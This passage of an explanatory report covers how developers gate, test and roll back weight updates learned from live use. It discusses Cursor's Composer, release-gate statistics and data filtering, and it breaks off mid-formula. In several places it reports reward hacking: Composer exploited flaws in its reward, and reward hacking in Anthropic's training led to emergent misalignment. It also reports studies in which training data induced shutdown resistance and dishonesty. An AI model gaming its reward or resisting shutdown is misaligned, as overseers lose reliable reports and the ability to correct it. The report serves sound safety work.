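# Gating, testing and rollback of weight updates learned during deployment

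## How deployed models learn from use, and the decision each update needs

A language model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, which are set during training. Developers usually finish training before release and leave the weights unchanged until the next release. A few developers now continue training after release. They record how people respond to the model in daily use, compute new weights from those responses, and put the new weights into service, sometimes within hours. Each such change, called a deployment-learned update, in effect produces a new model under the old name, so a person or an automatic procedure has to decide whether the new model is fit to replace the old one. The main tools for that decision are gating (setting checks that an update must pass), testing, and rollback (going back to an earlier version).

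### Train, freeze, evaluate, deploy

The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor, a company that makes a programming tool, built its model Composer 2 in the conventional order. The team started from Kimi K2.5, an openly available model with 1.04 trillion weights, and continued its pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text, on mostly code. The team then used reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts a task, a scoring rule gives the attempt a number called a reward, and the training procedure shifts the weights towards the kinds of attempt that scored well. The tasks ran in simulated copies of a Cursor session. The finished model scored 61.3 on CursorBench, the company's own set of problems from real software work, and 61.7 on the public Terminal-Bench.

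Developers usually freeze a model's weights after training. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, telling a chatbot that it did a good job has no effect on its weights, and an assistant that seems to remember a user is using notes stored in a separate database. The article gives two reasons why this is a good thing for current models. If a model updated on every comment, malicious users could push it towards racism, and even well-meaning users would probably make it forget its original training. Researchers call the second problem catastrophic forgetting. New learning overwrites old skills because both are stored in the same weights.

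Freezing also keeps test results valid. A test result describes one checkpoint, a saved copy of all the model's weights at one moment. While that checkpoint stays in service, its pre-release scores remain true of the model, though perhaps not of the product around it, whose instructions and tools may change. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues argue in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (2026) that current practice relies heavily on this. Developers test a system as a fixed object at release and calibrate their post-release monitors on the same checkpoint. Once an update ships, the old results describe a model that is no longer in use.

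### Three levels of learning after release

Systems can adapt after release without any change to their weights. Pacchiardi and colleagues classify the ways they adapt by where the learning is stored. At the first level, the model accumulates information during a conversation and loses it when the session ends. At the second, the system writes to an external store that it can read in later sessions. At the third, experience changes the model's weights.

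*Eliminate Agent Accuracy Loss with Long-Term Cortex Memory*, from the data company Snowflake, gives an example of the second level. A sales assistant counts 11,450 orders for 2025 when the right answer is 10,891, because it has included test orders. A user clicks thumbs-down. A second program drafts a diagnosis, and a person who knows the business approves the lesson to exclude test orders. When a different user asks a similar question about 2026, the assistant looks up the lesson and answers correctly, with its weights unchanged.

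Anyone can read that lesson, and anyone with access can delete it. A weight update spreads its lessons over many weights, none of which stands for "exclude test orders", and it affects every user of the new checkpoint, whether or not the lesson suits them. The third level, the subject here, therefore needs its own release decision.

Pacchiardi and colleagues describe the first two levels as already in wide use and the third as still under research. That seems right for systems that would learn separately for each user, but it is already out of date for a simpler arrangement, in which a developer pools the reactions of many users, computes one new checkpoint, and serves it to everybody. Each checkpoint stays fixed while in use, so the developer can check the new weights before shipping them. Some research designs don't allow for this step. Google's Titans architecture, which Transformer also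 describes, attaches a small memory module that changes its own weights in real time whenever something surprising happens.

### One cycle at Cursor

The best-documented case of pooled learning is Composer, the Cursor model that reads files, runs commands and edits code for programmers. (SpaceX bought Cursor in August 2026, and the tool became Grok Build on 30 November, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026).) *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes the process. The current checkpoint serves users while software on their machines records how they react. Cursor collects billions of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, from these interactions and distils them into rewards. The training system then calculates and applies a change to the weights. Because the updated model may be unexpectedly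 worse, the team runs it on its evaluation suites, including CursorBench, to check for significant regressions. If the results are good, Cursor deploys the new checkpoint. The whole process takes about five hours, which would allow up to 33 releases a week.

Simulation worked well enough to build the model, but Jackson and colleagues say live users are still needed because a developer can simulate a computer quite faithfully but not the person directing it. Learning from live users is harder in other ways, however. In an interview for Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplies some of Cursor's training infrastructure, pointed out that in simulation a model can make 16 or 128 attempts at the same task, and the trainer learns from the differences between them. With a real user, the model gets one attempt, and a bad one spoils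 that person's work. Federico Cassano, who leads the research on Composer, added that the model has to be good before live learning can begin, since people will not use a bad model and so will not give it feedback.

The hurry comes from the mathematics. Cursor published more of it for Tab, an earlier and much smaller model that suggests the programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, illustrate the reward with a simplified version: 0.75 when the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 when the user rejects it, and 0 when the model shows nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing a suggestion earns on average

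0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so a model that maximises reward will speak up only when it has at least a one-in-four chance of being right. To improve the model, the trainer uses the policy gradient theorem. Write π(a|s) for the probability that the model takes action a in situation s, and R for the reward. The theorem states that average reward rises fastest if the weights move in the direction

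E[ R · ∇ log π(a|s) ],

where E is an average over actions that the current model itself takes and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights. In plain terms, accepted suggestions become more likely and rejected ones less likely.

The formula requires actions from the current model, so after one update it no longer strictly applies to the recorded actions, which all came from the predecessor. Engineers call data from the current model on-policy, and the straightforward way to get more of it is to deploy the new weights and collect data again. For Tab, rolling out a checkpoint and collecting the next batch of data took 1.5 to 2 hours. Deployment is therefore a step in this kind of training, and a check that delays deployment also delays training. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain mention no test suite between one Tab checkpoint and the next, though they may have used one.

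Tab made 21% fewer suggestions and its acceptance rate rose 28%, so users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) with fewer interruptions. The evidence for Composer comes from an A/B test, in which some users get one version and some another. The test used Composer 1.5, which Cursor had launched as an ordinary named release in February 2026 (*Introducing Composer 1.5*). Live learning raised the rate at which the agent's edits stayed in the codebase by 2.28%, and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13% and latency, the delay before an answer, by 10.3%.

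These are modest gains on measures that matter to users, reported by the company that sells the product. Jackson and colleagues give no sample size or margin of error, and they do not state whether the percentages are relative. If 10 in 100 follow-ups had been dissatisfied, a relative cut of 3.13% would leave about 9.7, while a cut of 3.13 percentage points would leave about 6.9. A single comparison also cannot show whether such gains compound as new checkpoints ship every few hours, as Daily Dose of Data Science, a teaching site, argues they do. The team does not report the pass marks for its evaluation suites or how many candidates failed them. It does report that Composer learned to exploit flaws in the reward.

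### Who else ships weights learned from use

Cassano, speaking a few weeks after the launch of Composer 2, confirmed that Cursor was updating the model from user signals and shipping a new version every few hours. He expected the interval to shorten for a while and then lengthen, because agents that work for hours on one task return their feedback later. It is less clear whether the five-hour interval still held at the end of 2026. Lee Robinson of Cursor, in a talk published by AI Engineer as *Recursive Model Improvement* (2026), described thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and A/B tests between checkpoints, but the published summary gives no interval. In December, *Cursor vira Grok Build* (Exame, 2026) still listed Composer among the renamed product's own models.

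The evidence from other companies is weaker. Cognition, which makes the rival programming tool Windsurf, writes that feedback from production directly drives its training runs. In its example, though, engineers noticed that the model lacked certain search tools, built them and retrained. People acted on the feedback, and the process need not have involved any reward computed from users' clicks. *RL in Real Life*, by the venture capital firm Greylock, goes further and names both Cursor and Cognition as early adopters of online RL on accepted code suggestions. An investor's remark is weaker support than an engineering account, and neither Cognition nor Greylock says how often the updates happen.

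Trajectory, a young company, sells the same loop as a service. Its customers connect an open model to their product, and the platform retrains the model on the feedback. Inc. Russia lists the legal software company Harvey, the finance company Rogo and the chipmaker Nvidia among its clients, and reports that the founders insist on keeping people in control of training. How often these clients replace their models' weights is not public.

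According to Basenor's *Grok 4.20 Is Live*, the capabilities of Grok 4.20, a chatbot model that xAI released as a public beta in February 2026, update every week from real-world usage. AIgazine also describes a weekly learning cycle. Both accounts are second-hand, and both are consistent with engineers retraining the model each week on whatever data they like, so the claim is safest treated as rumour. Only one company, with two models, is therefore confirmed to ship weights computed from users' reactions several times a day.

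### Ship, hold, ship to a few, or revert

When a cycle produces new weights, the version now serving users is the incumbent, and the updated version that might replace it is the candidate. The release gate is the set of checks, with pass marks, that the candidate must clear before it serves users. Its main purpose is to find regressions, which are things the incumbent did acceptably and the candidate does worse.

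The developer can ship the candidate to everyone, making it the new incumbent, or hold it and leave the current incumbent in place. The developer can also serve the candidate first to a small share of users or requests, called a canary cohort. If nothing goes wrong, the developer can raise that share in steps, which is called a staged rollout. If a version already in service turns out badly, the developer can roll back by returning traffic to an earlier checkpoint, if they kept one.

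Cognition chose a limited release for its model SWE-1.6. An unfinished checkpoint scored 11% higher than its predecessor on SWE-Bench Pro, a public coding benchmark, so a gate based only on that score would have passed it. But the checkpoint also overthought problems and checked its own work too much. In *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update*, Cognition announced that a small subset of users would get it early so that their feedback could guide the remaining tuning.

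Whatever the developer chooses, it can go wrong in two ways: it can ship a bad update, or block a good one. Let p now be the probability, after all the checks, that the candidate is worse than the incumbent. Let L be the loss from shipping a bad update and G the benefit forgone by blocking a good one. Shipping has an expected loss of pL and holding one of (1 − p)G, so shipping is the better bet when

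p < G / (G + L).

If L, the harm from a bad update, is nine times the benefit of a good one, the developer should ship only when p, the probability that the update is bad, is below 10%. If the harm is 99 times the benefit, as it might be for a safety fault, the limit falls to 1% and the checks have to supply far stronger evidence. A canary cohort reduces L because fewer people encounter the fault. This works for faults whose harm grows with the number of users exposed. It helps much less when an agent can do serious harm while serving a single user, such as deleting the wrong database.

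For a given amount of test data, a stricter pass mark blocks more bad updates but also more good ones, and only better evidence reduces both errors. When evidence is limited, much depends on whether the gate passes or blocks updates by default. Cursor's check, as Jackson and colleagues describe it, looks for "no significant regressions". If "significant" has its statistical meaning, a candidate passes unless the tests detect a loss, and a small or noisy suite will detect few. A gate could instead require the tests to show that any loss is smaller than a stated amount, but it would then block good updates when evidence is limited. Jackson and colleagues may mean "significant" only in the everyday sense, which would leave the default to whoever reads the results.

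Frequent updating changes the consequences of both blocking a good update and releasing a bad one. Blocking one good update does little harm in itself, because another candidate will be ready in five hours and a single cycle's improvement is probably tiny. But a blocked candidate is never deployed, so it produces no on-policy data, and the trainer has to start again from the incumbent's weights. A bad update that is released harms users for a few hours, or until someone notices, and its conversations become training data for its successor.

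## Regression tests before release

Catching a bad update takes the least effort before it reaches users. In an offline gate, the developer runs the candidate model and the current one on the same fixed set of tasks and compares their answers. Cursor does this with its evaluation suites in each cycle. How well the gate catches bad updates depends on the tasks and at least as much on the rule for deciding from the answers whether to release the candidate.

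### What an offline gate runs

Capability suites test whether the model can still do the work, using programming problems, questions with known answers or long tasks in a simulated computer. Safety suites contain requests that the model should refuse, attempts to trick it, and harmless requests that it should still answer. Behaviour suites cover conduct with no strictly right answer, such as whether the model flatters people or edits files that nobody asked it to touch. Developers can also replay tasks that earlier versions failed. Developers need to break down all these results by user group and task type, because a candidate that gains a point overall may have lost ten points on database work.

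Testing a candidate on the incumbent's past failures can overstate its improvement. In *The Frontier Must Grow*, Schröder (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, over three rounds to predict what short programs print. He tested it on 889 programs selected because the untrained model had failed each of them in all four attempts. After one round, the four trained copies had together fixed 422 items and broken 8. On 2,340 new programs not selected by failure, the same round gained only 0.4 points, with an interval from −1.6 to 2.3. Most of the first gain came from the selection. The incumbent's failures leave almost nothing for the candidate to break, so luck mostly raises its score. Once a later version has fixed a failure, the task becomes a useful regression test.

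### Which results block a release

The gate automatically holds a candidate that misses the pass mark on a blocking suite. Results from informative suites go to a person, who weighs them with the other evidence. Making every suite blocking would hold back more harmless candidates, because each suite adds its own false alarms. If a gate has 20 independent blocking checks, and each wrongly fails a harmless candidate 5% of the time, the gate will hold 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, of harmless candidates. To bring that below 5%, each check would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.25%, which takes much more test data.

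The blocking list therefore has to be short. It would naturally include safety failures, losses on core tasks that earlier versions handled, and faults a program can verify, such as a model that fails to load. Scores from a model grader, or for a group with only a few dozen items, are usually too noisy to block a release by themselves, though someone should read the answers after a large drop. *LLM Evolution as an Industry-Scale Ecosystem* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a survey mostly by Huawei researchers, proposes that regression risk should decide each release, with a rollback ready. The risk with results that don't block a release is that people can overrule them, as OpenAI did with its testers' doubts about a GPT-4o update in 2025.

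### Fixes, breaks and the net score

Suppose a candidate and its incumbent both attempt 2,000 items. The incumbent passes 1,400 and the candidate passes 1,420, a gain of one percentage point. The candidate could have fixed 20 items and broken none, fixed 60 and broken 40, or fixed 520 and broken 500. In the last case, the two models' results differ on about half the items, even though their scores are close.

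*Positive-Congruent Training*, a 2020 paper on image classifiers, defines a positive flip as an item that the old model got wrong and the new one gets right, and a negative flip as the reverse. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) reports negative flips in ordinary releases of open language models. When asked for the loudest animal on Earth, Qwen2.5 correctly chose the blue whale, but its successor, Qwen3, chose the howler monkey. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, each of five new versions failed between 10 and 17 of the usable problems that its predecessor had solved. The predecessors had solved between 43 and 125 of them, so each update broke at least 8% of the working cases.

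Those were full version changes, far larger than one cycle of live learning, but small updates are not obviously safer. *MUSCLE* (2024) reports more negative flips where the new model's gain over the old one was smaller, and *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) reports that regressions were common even after very slight changes to training. The developer has to run the items to find out which ones break, because this is hard to predict. Sheng and Lu found that the old model's low confidence did not fully explain the flips, and no warning sign they tried worked best for every task and update.

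Published flip rates use different denominators. *Positive-Congruent Training* divides by all items, so the 40 breaks in the example give a rate of 2%. Sheng and Lu divide by the 1,400 items that the incumbent passed, which gives 2.9%. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) also divides by the candidate's errors. That gives 40 out of 580, so about 7% of the candidate's errors are on items that the incumbent passed.

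### The paired test

To judge whether 60 fixes against 40 breaks could be luck, set aside the 1,900 items on which both versions passed or both failed. If neither version were better, each of the 100 flips would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 60 to 40 is

p = 2 × [C(100, 60) + C(100, 61) + … + C(100, 100)] / 2¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.057,

where C(100, k) counts the ways to choose k flips out of 100. Statisticians call this the exact sign test, or the exact form of McNemar's test. McNemar's shortcut, (60 − 40)²/(60 + 40) = 4, gives p ≈ 0.046, or 0.057 with the usual correction for small samples. A gate with a pass mark of 0.05 could ship or hold this candidate depending on which formula an engineer picked.

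Pairing the items makes the test far more sensitive. If the developer had run the versions on two different sets of 2,000 items, the same pass rates of 70% and 71% would give p ≈ 0.49, because chance differences in difficulty between the sets could easily produce a gap that small.

The test concerns only the direction of the net change. Even at p = 0.0001, the 40 broken cases would still be broken, and if the items mirrored real traffic, 2% of all requests would have gone from success to failure. The kinds of task that break also matter. Forty failures spread across all kinds of task may be tolerable, but if 30 of them were among 100 database tasks, the candidate would have lost much of a skill that some customers may rely on all day. A gate therefore needs to limit negative flips, both overall and within each important group, in addition to checking the net score.

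### Testing for improvement and testing for no real loss

A gate can require proof that an update improves the model, or only proof that any loss is smaller than a stated amount. The second kind of gate runs a non-inferiority test, and the stated amount is the non-inferiority margin. Researchers developed the method for clinical trials, where a new drug may be worth having if it is almost as effective as the old one and cheaper or gentler.

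With f fixes and b breaks on n items, the lowest plausible change at 95% one-sided confidence is approximately

(f − b)/n − 1.645 × √(f + b)/n.

The candidate passes if this figure is greater than the negative of the margin. The figure is 1.0 − 0.8 = +0.2 points for a candidate with 60 fixes and 40 breaks, and −0.5 − 0.7 = −1.2 points for a weaker candidate with 30 fixes and 40 breaks. The table shows the results of applying five rules to both candidates.

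| Rule | 60 fixes, 40 breaks | 30 fixes, 40 breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Ship if the score rises | ship | hold |
| Ship if a one-sided sign test shows a gain (p < 0.05) | ship (p = 0.028) | hold |
| Ship unless a one-sided sign test shows a loss (p < 0.05) | ship | ship (p = 0.14) |
| Ship if any loss is under 1 point | ship | hold |
| Ship if any loss is under 2 points | ship | ship |

Under the third rule, one reading of Cursor's check, the weaker candidate ships because 30 fixes and 40 breaks are too little evidence that it is worse.

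The margin also determines how large the suite must be. If a share d of items flips and the candidate is exactly as good as the incumbent, the candidate has an 80% chance of passing when the suite has about 6.2 × d/m² items, where m is the margin. With 5% of items flipping, as in the example, a margin of five points needs about 125 items, two points about 770, one point about 3,100 and half a point about 12,400.

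The margin, meaning how much worse than the current model an update may score, is better chosen from the harm one extra failure does and how often users would meet it than from the test suite available. On a coding suite with a 70% pass rate, losing a point may be acceptable if the update is faster. On a safety suite, the same loss could be disastrous. If the current model mishandles 0.5% of dangerous requests, a one-point margin would permit 1.5%, three times as many. Safety margins therefore have to be small fractions of the existing failure rate, and showing that an update stays within them takes very large suites. Even 300 dangerous prompts without a failure are consistent with a true failure rate of about 1%. When a suite is too small to show that an update is within the margin, it is sensible to block the update on any new serious failure and have a person read that failure.

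*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) tested the effect of a margin over repeated updates. The updates changed an agent's harness (the prompts, memory and tools around the model) but not the model's weights. The paper's gate, TRUST, accepted a candidate only on evidence that it was less than 10 points worse than the incumbent. The paper compared TRUST with a greedy gate, which accepted any candidate with a higher validation score, over 30 rounds on three benchmarks with two models. On held-out items, 45.59% of the updates that the greedy gate accepted were no improvement, compared with 2.78% for TRUST. The average worst fall from an earlier peak was 4.96 points under the greedy gate and 0.05 under TRUST.

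TRUST accepted only 11% to 21% of the candidates that were real improvements, whereas the greedy gate accepted 38% to 60%. TRUST still finished ahead in four of the six settings because it lost so little of what it had gained. When Gao and colleagues widened the margin, TRUST accepted more good updates and more bad ones, and the final gain rose only up to a point. They don't give a method for finding the best margin. Their formal guarantee is also looser than the measured result, since it is only that, on average, no more than 30% of accepted updates are worse by 10 points or more.

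### Two gates specified in detail

Schröder describes the most complete gate for weight changes in the recent literature. His system trains an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to a fixed model, and releases it only if it passes four checks on material not used in its training. A check with no measurement counts as failed.

The improvement check is a one-sided sign test at the 0.05 level. Each family of related tasks counts once, so twenty near-copies of one problem do not count as twenty pieces of evidence. The retention check allows accuracy to drop by at most 0.05 on the held-out suite of each earlier release. The anchor check allows a drop of at most 0.02 on a frozen suite of general tasks. The serving check confirms that the live server has loaded the right adapter and that its answers agree with the tested model's on at least 75% of up to eight tasks.

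Schröder tightened the improvement check after finding a flaw in it. The check had excluded attempts in which the agent reached hidden test material. In one comparison the old version solved 21 of 46 tasks, with 9 attempts excluded, and the new version solved 15, with 19 excluded. Yet the new version won the sign test on the remaining tasks by 5 wins to 3. Such attempts now count as unsolved, and the new version must solve at least as many tasks in total as the old one.

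The retention and anchor limits apply to the observed drop and ignore its uncertainty, so they are not non-inferiority tests. Schröder points out that on an anchor suite of 40 questions, one net lost answer is a drop of 0.025 and fails the check. If four answers flip by chance, an equally good candidate has a net loss 31% of the time. The retention check has a further problem when a release has taught the model new facts. That release's held-out suite contains facts the model never learned, so a later pass does not show that the model still knows the ones it did learn. The 60-to-40 candidate would pass the improvement check at p = 0.028 if its items were independent, because no check limits the number of breaks.

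There is little evidence on how the four checks perform together, because Schröder's main experiments used a simpler gate that passed any net gain. That gate accepted all 24 candidates in two series, but a separate examiner found that two of them did not improve on their predecessors. Those two had won 13 to 8 and 7 to 5 at the gate, and a sign test at 0.05 would have stopped both. The sign test would also have stopped a candidate that won 25 to 19 at the gate and then 99 to 55 on the exam. On harder software-repair tasks, Schröder applied the same kind of sign test to an adapter that solved 23 of 46 tasks on average, against 20 for the untrained model. The adapter won 18 families, lost 12 and tied 16, giving p = 0.18. It needed to win 20 of the 30 untied families to pass.

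*AgentDevel* (Zhang, 2026) bases the release decision mainly on flips, the test cases that change between pass and fail from one version to the next. Its pipeline revises an agent's blueprint (its prompts, code and tools), not its weights. Each round produces one candidate with a stated purpose, such as ending a certain kind of invalid tool call. The gate treats breaks (pass to fail) as the main risk and checks whether fixes (fail to pass) are concentrated on the faults the change was meant to correct. It has no fixed thresholds.

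On StableToolBench, a test of tool use, the gate rejected 3 of 11 candidates. One of them fixed 42 cases, the most of any candidate, but broke 28, so a gate based on the net score would have shipped it. The accepted versions broke no more than 0.7% of working cases. Zhang also ran the pipeline with and without the gate on WebArena, where agents carry out tasks on websites. With the gate, the accepted updates broke 18 cases in total and the final test score was 34.2%. Without it, the updates broke 95 and four releases exceeded a preset limit on regressions, but the final score was slightly higher at 35.0%.

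That last comparison is fairly persuasive about breaks on the development tasks, but the pipeline used those same tasks to diagnose faults. The full version passed 78.5% of them and 34.2% of the unseen test, so a flip count on familiar tasks is much weaker evidence about new ones. The check that an edit served its purpose also relies on an engineer being able to name the fault that a prompt edit should fix. It has no direct counterpart for a deployment-learned update, because a gradient computed from thousands of reactions has no list of intended fixes.

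### Where the noise comes from

Flips often don't reflect a difference between two versions, although all of these rules assume they do. Most products sample their answers with some randomness, controlled by a setting called temperature, so the same model can pass an item once and fail it the next time. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026), an independent researcher's study, tested small models that revised their own prompts, sampling answers at a temperature of 0.7 in a setting where no large improvement was available. A rule that kept any change with a higher score on 40 items accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, and 72% to 100% of them brought no gain on a separate audit set. The most fragile model lost 4.9 points.

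Setting the temperature to zero can remove this randomness, but the model being tested then behaves differently from the one users get, and some variation may remain. When Schröder compared the untrained model with itself on short programs at temperature zero, he found no flips. But when he ran one adapter three times on 46 agent tasks, it solved 30, 31 and 26, and any two runs disagreed on 9 to 12 tasks. Some of the variation came from the server, whose arithmetic changes slightly with the number of requests it processes together, and he could not trace the rest. A gate therefore needs to be calibrated by running the incumbent against itself, which shows how many flips the gate will record when nothing has changed.

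Graders also make errors. These are usually small when a program can check the answer, as with unit tests, but developers often use another language model to grade tone, helpfulness or honesty. If that model misjudged 5% of answers at random, the gate in the 2,000-item example would record about 270 flips, of which only about 90 would be genuine. The expected net gain would shrink from 20 items to 18, and the typical p-value would rise from 0.057 to around 0.3. A consistent bias, such as a preference for long answers, is worse because testing more items won't average it out and the candidate may have learned to exploit it. Schröder lets a model act as judge only if at least 90% of the answers it passes are correct, and never on its own output. This still allows up to one in ten passed answers to be wrong and doesn't limit how many good answers the judge fails. Zhang uses programmatic checks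 wherever they exist and acknowledges that the model critic used elsewhere may be biased or inconsistent.

In tests of agents, the test environment can fail too. In Schröder's experiments with a larger model, about a hundred agents shared one graphics card, and the server slowed until a time limit cut off correct attempts. The incumbent's score fell far below its score at a fifth of the load. One candidate was promoted partly because the incumbent had been tested on an older server build that ended some attempts early. When the incumbent was retested on the newer build, the candidate's advantage disappeared. Schröder no longer bases decisions on a test if the server, environment or harness ended any attempt.

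### What repeated runs cost

The usual remedy is to run every item several times and average the results, which is expensive for agents. Schröder's comparison of three models on 46 tasks, with three runs each, took 414 complete attempts at repairing software. His repeated runs of one adapter varied by about 2.5 tasks, or 5.4 points. Averaging k runs divides that variation by √k, so reducing it to one point would take about 30 runs, or 1,380 attempts, for each version. The developer would still have only 46 different tasks, so for most purposes the money is better spent on new tasks.

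Stopping early can reduce the number of evaluations. The gate in *PACE* starts with a stake of 1 and goes through the items one by one, multiplying the stake by 1.5 for each fix and by 0.5 for each break. It accepts the candidate as soon as the stake reaches 20, which eight fixes in a row are enough to do. A candidate that is no better than the current model has at most a 5% chance of being accepted, however often the developer checks the stake. In a test with one large improvement to find, this used about 18% fewer evaluations than the greedy rule. However, the gate tends to reject candidates with modest gains. After 60 fixes and 40 breaks, the stake would be about 0.03, so the candidate would pass only if a lucky early streak had already raised the stake to 20.

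A developer can also repeat only the items that flipped. Rerunning 100 flipped items five times on both versions takes 1,000 runs, against 20,000 for the whole suite, and separates most of the real breaks from flips caused by chance. It misses any break in an item that the new version happened to pass the first time. That is probably acceptable for a coding suite, but for a short list of dangerous requests the developer should repeat every item, including those that both versions passed.

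## Checking the learning data and the size of the weight change

Regression tests can only find faults on the kinds of task they contain, and training on one subject can change a model's behaviour on another. A developer that trains on live use also has the training data before the update and both sets of weights afterwards. It can filter the data, predict what the model will learn from it, limit how much the weights change, and compare the candidate's internals with those of an earlier version.

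### Filtering the live data

In ordinary training, the developer chooses the examples. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* points out that a company can therefore remove tasks that reward bad conduct and mix in examples of good conduct. During deployment, the model learns to do well at whatever people ask for. The essay compares this with billing by the hour, which can make people less honest about how they spend their time.

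A basic filter drops conversations that contain private information or dangerous instructions, and feedback that seems to come from automated accounts. It should also check the rewards. Composer learned to exploit flaws in its reward, and a session in which an agent scores well without doing the task reinforces the wrong behaviour even if every line of the transcript looks fine. Some users may also give feedback to push the model in a direction they want. The general defence is to limit how much any one account, or group of related accounts, can contribute to an update.

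Filters are weaker when a model learns from each conversation as it happens because, as the essay notes, an attacker can present harmful examples one at a time. Pooled learning avoids part of this problem because the developer holds the whole batch before computing any weights and can look for patterns that no single conversation shows. A patient attacker could still spread the examples over many batches, so the filter also needs records from earlier cycles.

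### Harmless-looking data with broad effects

A filter checks what the data contain, which can be a poor guide to how training on them will change the model. In 2023 Qi, Zeng and colleagues reported that fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset) on a few hostile examples could erase a model's safety training, and that ordinary data could weaken it too. Later studies, which Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) review in *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, found more damage when the new data were unlike the old or when the model trained too heavily on a few examples. In one of these studies, ten harmless examples were enough to make a model comply with harmful requests.

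Emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues reported in 2025, is the broadest effect of this kind. They trained a model to write code with hidden security flaws, and it then began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025), Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues reproduced the effect in a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, by training it on sets of 5,400 subtly bad answers about code, law, medicine or security. They then asked the model general questions and had a language model grade the replies.

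Before training, 0.08% of the replies were misaligned. Training on the flawed code raised the share to 4.0%, and training on each of the other three datasets raised it to between 20% and 26%. Training on good answers mostly did no harm, although the good code raised the share to 1.3%. Each figure comes from a single run, so the rise after the good code may be noise.

Reinforcement learning can also cause emergent misalignment. In November 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic reported that it arose from reward hacking (earning reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring) in the company's production training. This is closer to live updating than training on a dataset of bad medical advice, because the reward hacks arise during training rather than being written in advance.

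A careful reader could have rejected the flawed medical answers because they were wrong. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) looked for data that such a reader would accept. They chose eight behaviours, including resisting shutdown, treating drunk driving as normal and answering as if in the nineteenth century. They then ran automated searches for sets of about 150 questions and answers that would induce one of these behaviours in a very small model, Qwen3-1.7B, while reading like ordinary training data.

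The searches produced 9,119 candidate datasets, and 6,575 still showed the effect when a stronger model judged the replies. One of them contains everyday questions unrelated to distress, yet the model trained on it apologized repeatedly when criticized.

Many of these effects were small, and some disappeared when the researchers trained on the same data again. The researchers deliberately searched for these datasets, so their number does not show how often ordinary data have such effects. But Ye and colleagues cite a commercial example, in which Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7 on a dataset of business skills and later found that the data had made the model more dishonest.

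### Predicting what a batch will teach

The easiest way to predict what an update will do is to read the learning data. Ye and colleagues asked machine learning researchers which of the eight behaviours each of 64 of their datasets would induce. Most of the datasets induced several, so a random guess was right half the time. The 21 researchers who passed an attention check were right 63% of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading commercial model, was right 86%.

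Both scores are inflated because about two-thirds of the datasets increased resistance to shutdown, and anyone who gave that answer every time would have beaten the human experts. On the stricter count, which accepts only the behaviour each search had aimed for, the model still clearly did better, with 57% against the experts' 21% and 12.5% for guessing. It makes sense to have the model read each batch and list possible side effects, which the developer then adds to the behaviour tests for that candidate. A batch should not pass just because the model predicts no side effects.

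A developer can also train a small model on the batch first and test that model. Of the datasets that Ye and colleagues found with their very small model, 82% had the same effect on a model eight times larger. However, this figure covers only effects that appeared in the small model, so it does not show how many appear only in large models. In the original work on emergent misalignment, the effect was strongest in large models.

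Persona vectors, a method from Anthropic (2025), use the model's own internal activity. As a model processes text it computes long lists of intermediate numbers, called activations. To build a vector for a trait such as malice, researchers ask the model the same questions under two instructions, one to be evil and one to be helpful. As Kaczér and colleagues set it out, the vector is the difference between the average activations:

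e = average of h(evil answers) − average of h(helpful answers),

where h stands for the activations at a chosen layer of the model. The vector gives a direction, and a training answer y can then be scored by how much further it lies in that direction than y₀, the answer the model would have given unprompted:

score = [h(y) − h(y₀)] · e / |e|.

A batch with a high average score will probably strengthen the trait.

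This score needs to change for live learning. In on-policy data the model wrote every answer, so y and y₀ come from the same source and the scores average about zero whatever the batch teaches. The model learns from the rewards, so a better score is the average position of the accepted answers minus that of the rejected ones. If the accepted answers lean further towards flattery, the update will probably make the model more flattering, even though no single answer stands out.

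*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) applies similar reasoning to preference data, in which people have chosen one of two answers. The method finds the concepts inside the model that best separate chosen from rejected answers, and treats them as guesses about what the model will learn. The researchers checked such guesses in a large training run. This approach suits a release gate because nobody needs to name the trait beforehand. A persona vector exists only for a trait that someone thought to look for, and few developers would have looked for nineteenth-century manners.

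Later work supports the idea that the vectors capture something real, at least in supervised training, where the model imitates given answers. Kaczér and colleagues added the evil vector to the activations during training, so that fitting the data required less change to the weights in that direction. This technique, preventive steering, cut emergent misalignment by 96.6% on average across the four datasets.

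Steering failed badly in reinforcement learning. On school maths problems, ordinary training raised a small model's accuracy from 66% to 91%, but training with steering at the same strength lowered it to 38%. Live updates mostly use reinforcement learning, so steering looks like a poor choice for them. Scoring the data doesn't change the training, so it avoids this risk.

### Limiting how far the model may move

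If a developer cannot foresee every effect of a batch, it can still limit the total change. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from a reference version, meaning a fixed earlier version that the developer has fully tested. Let P(y) be the probability that the candidate gives response y to a prompt, and Q(y) the probability that the reference version gives it. Then

D = Σ P(y) × ln[P(y)/Q(y)],

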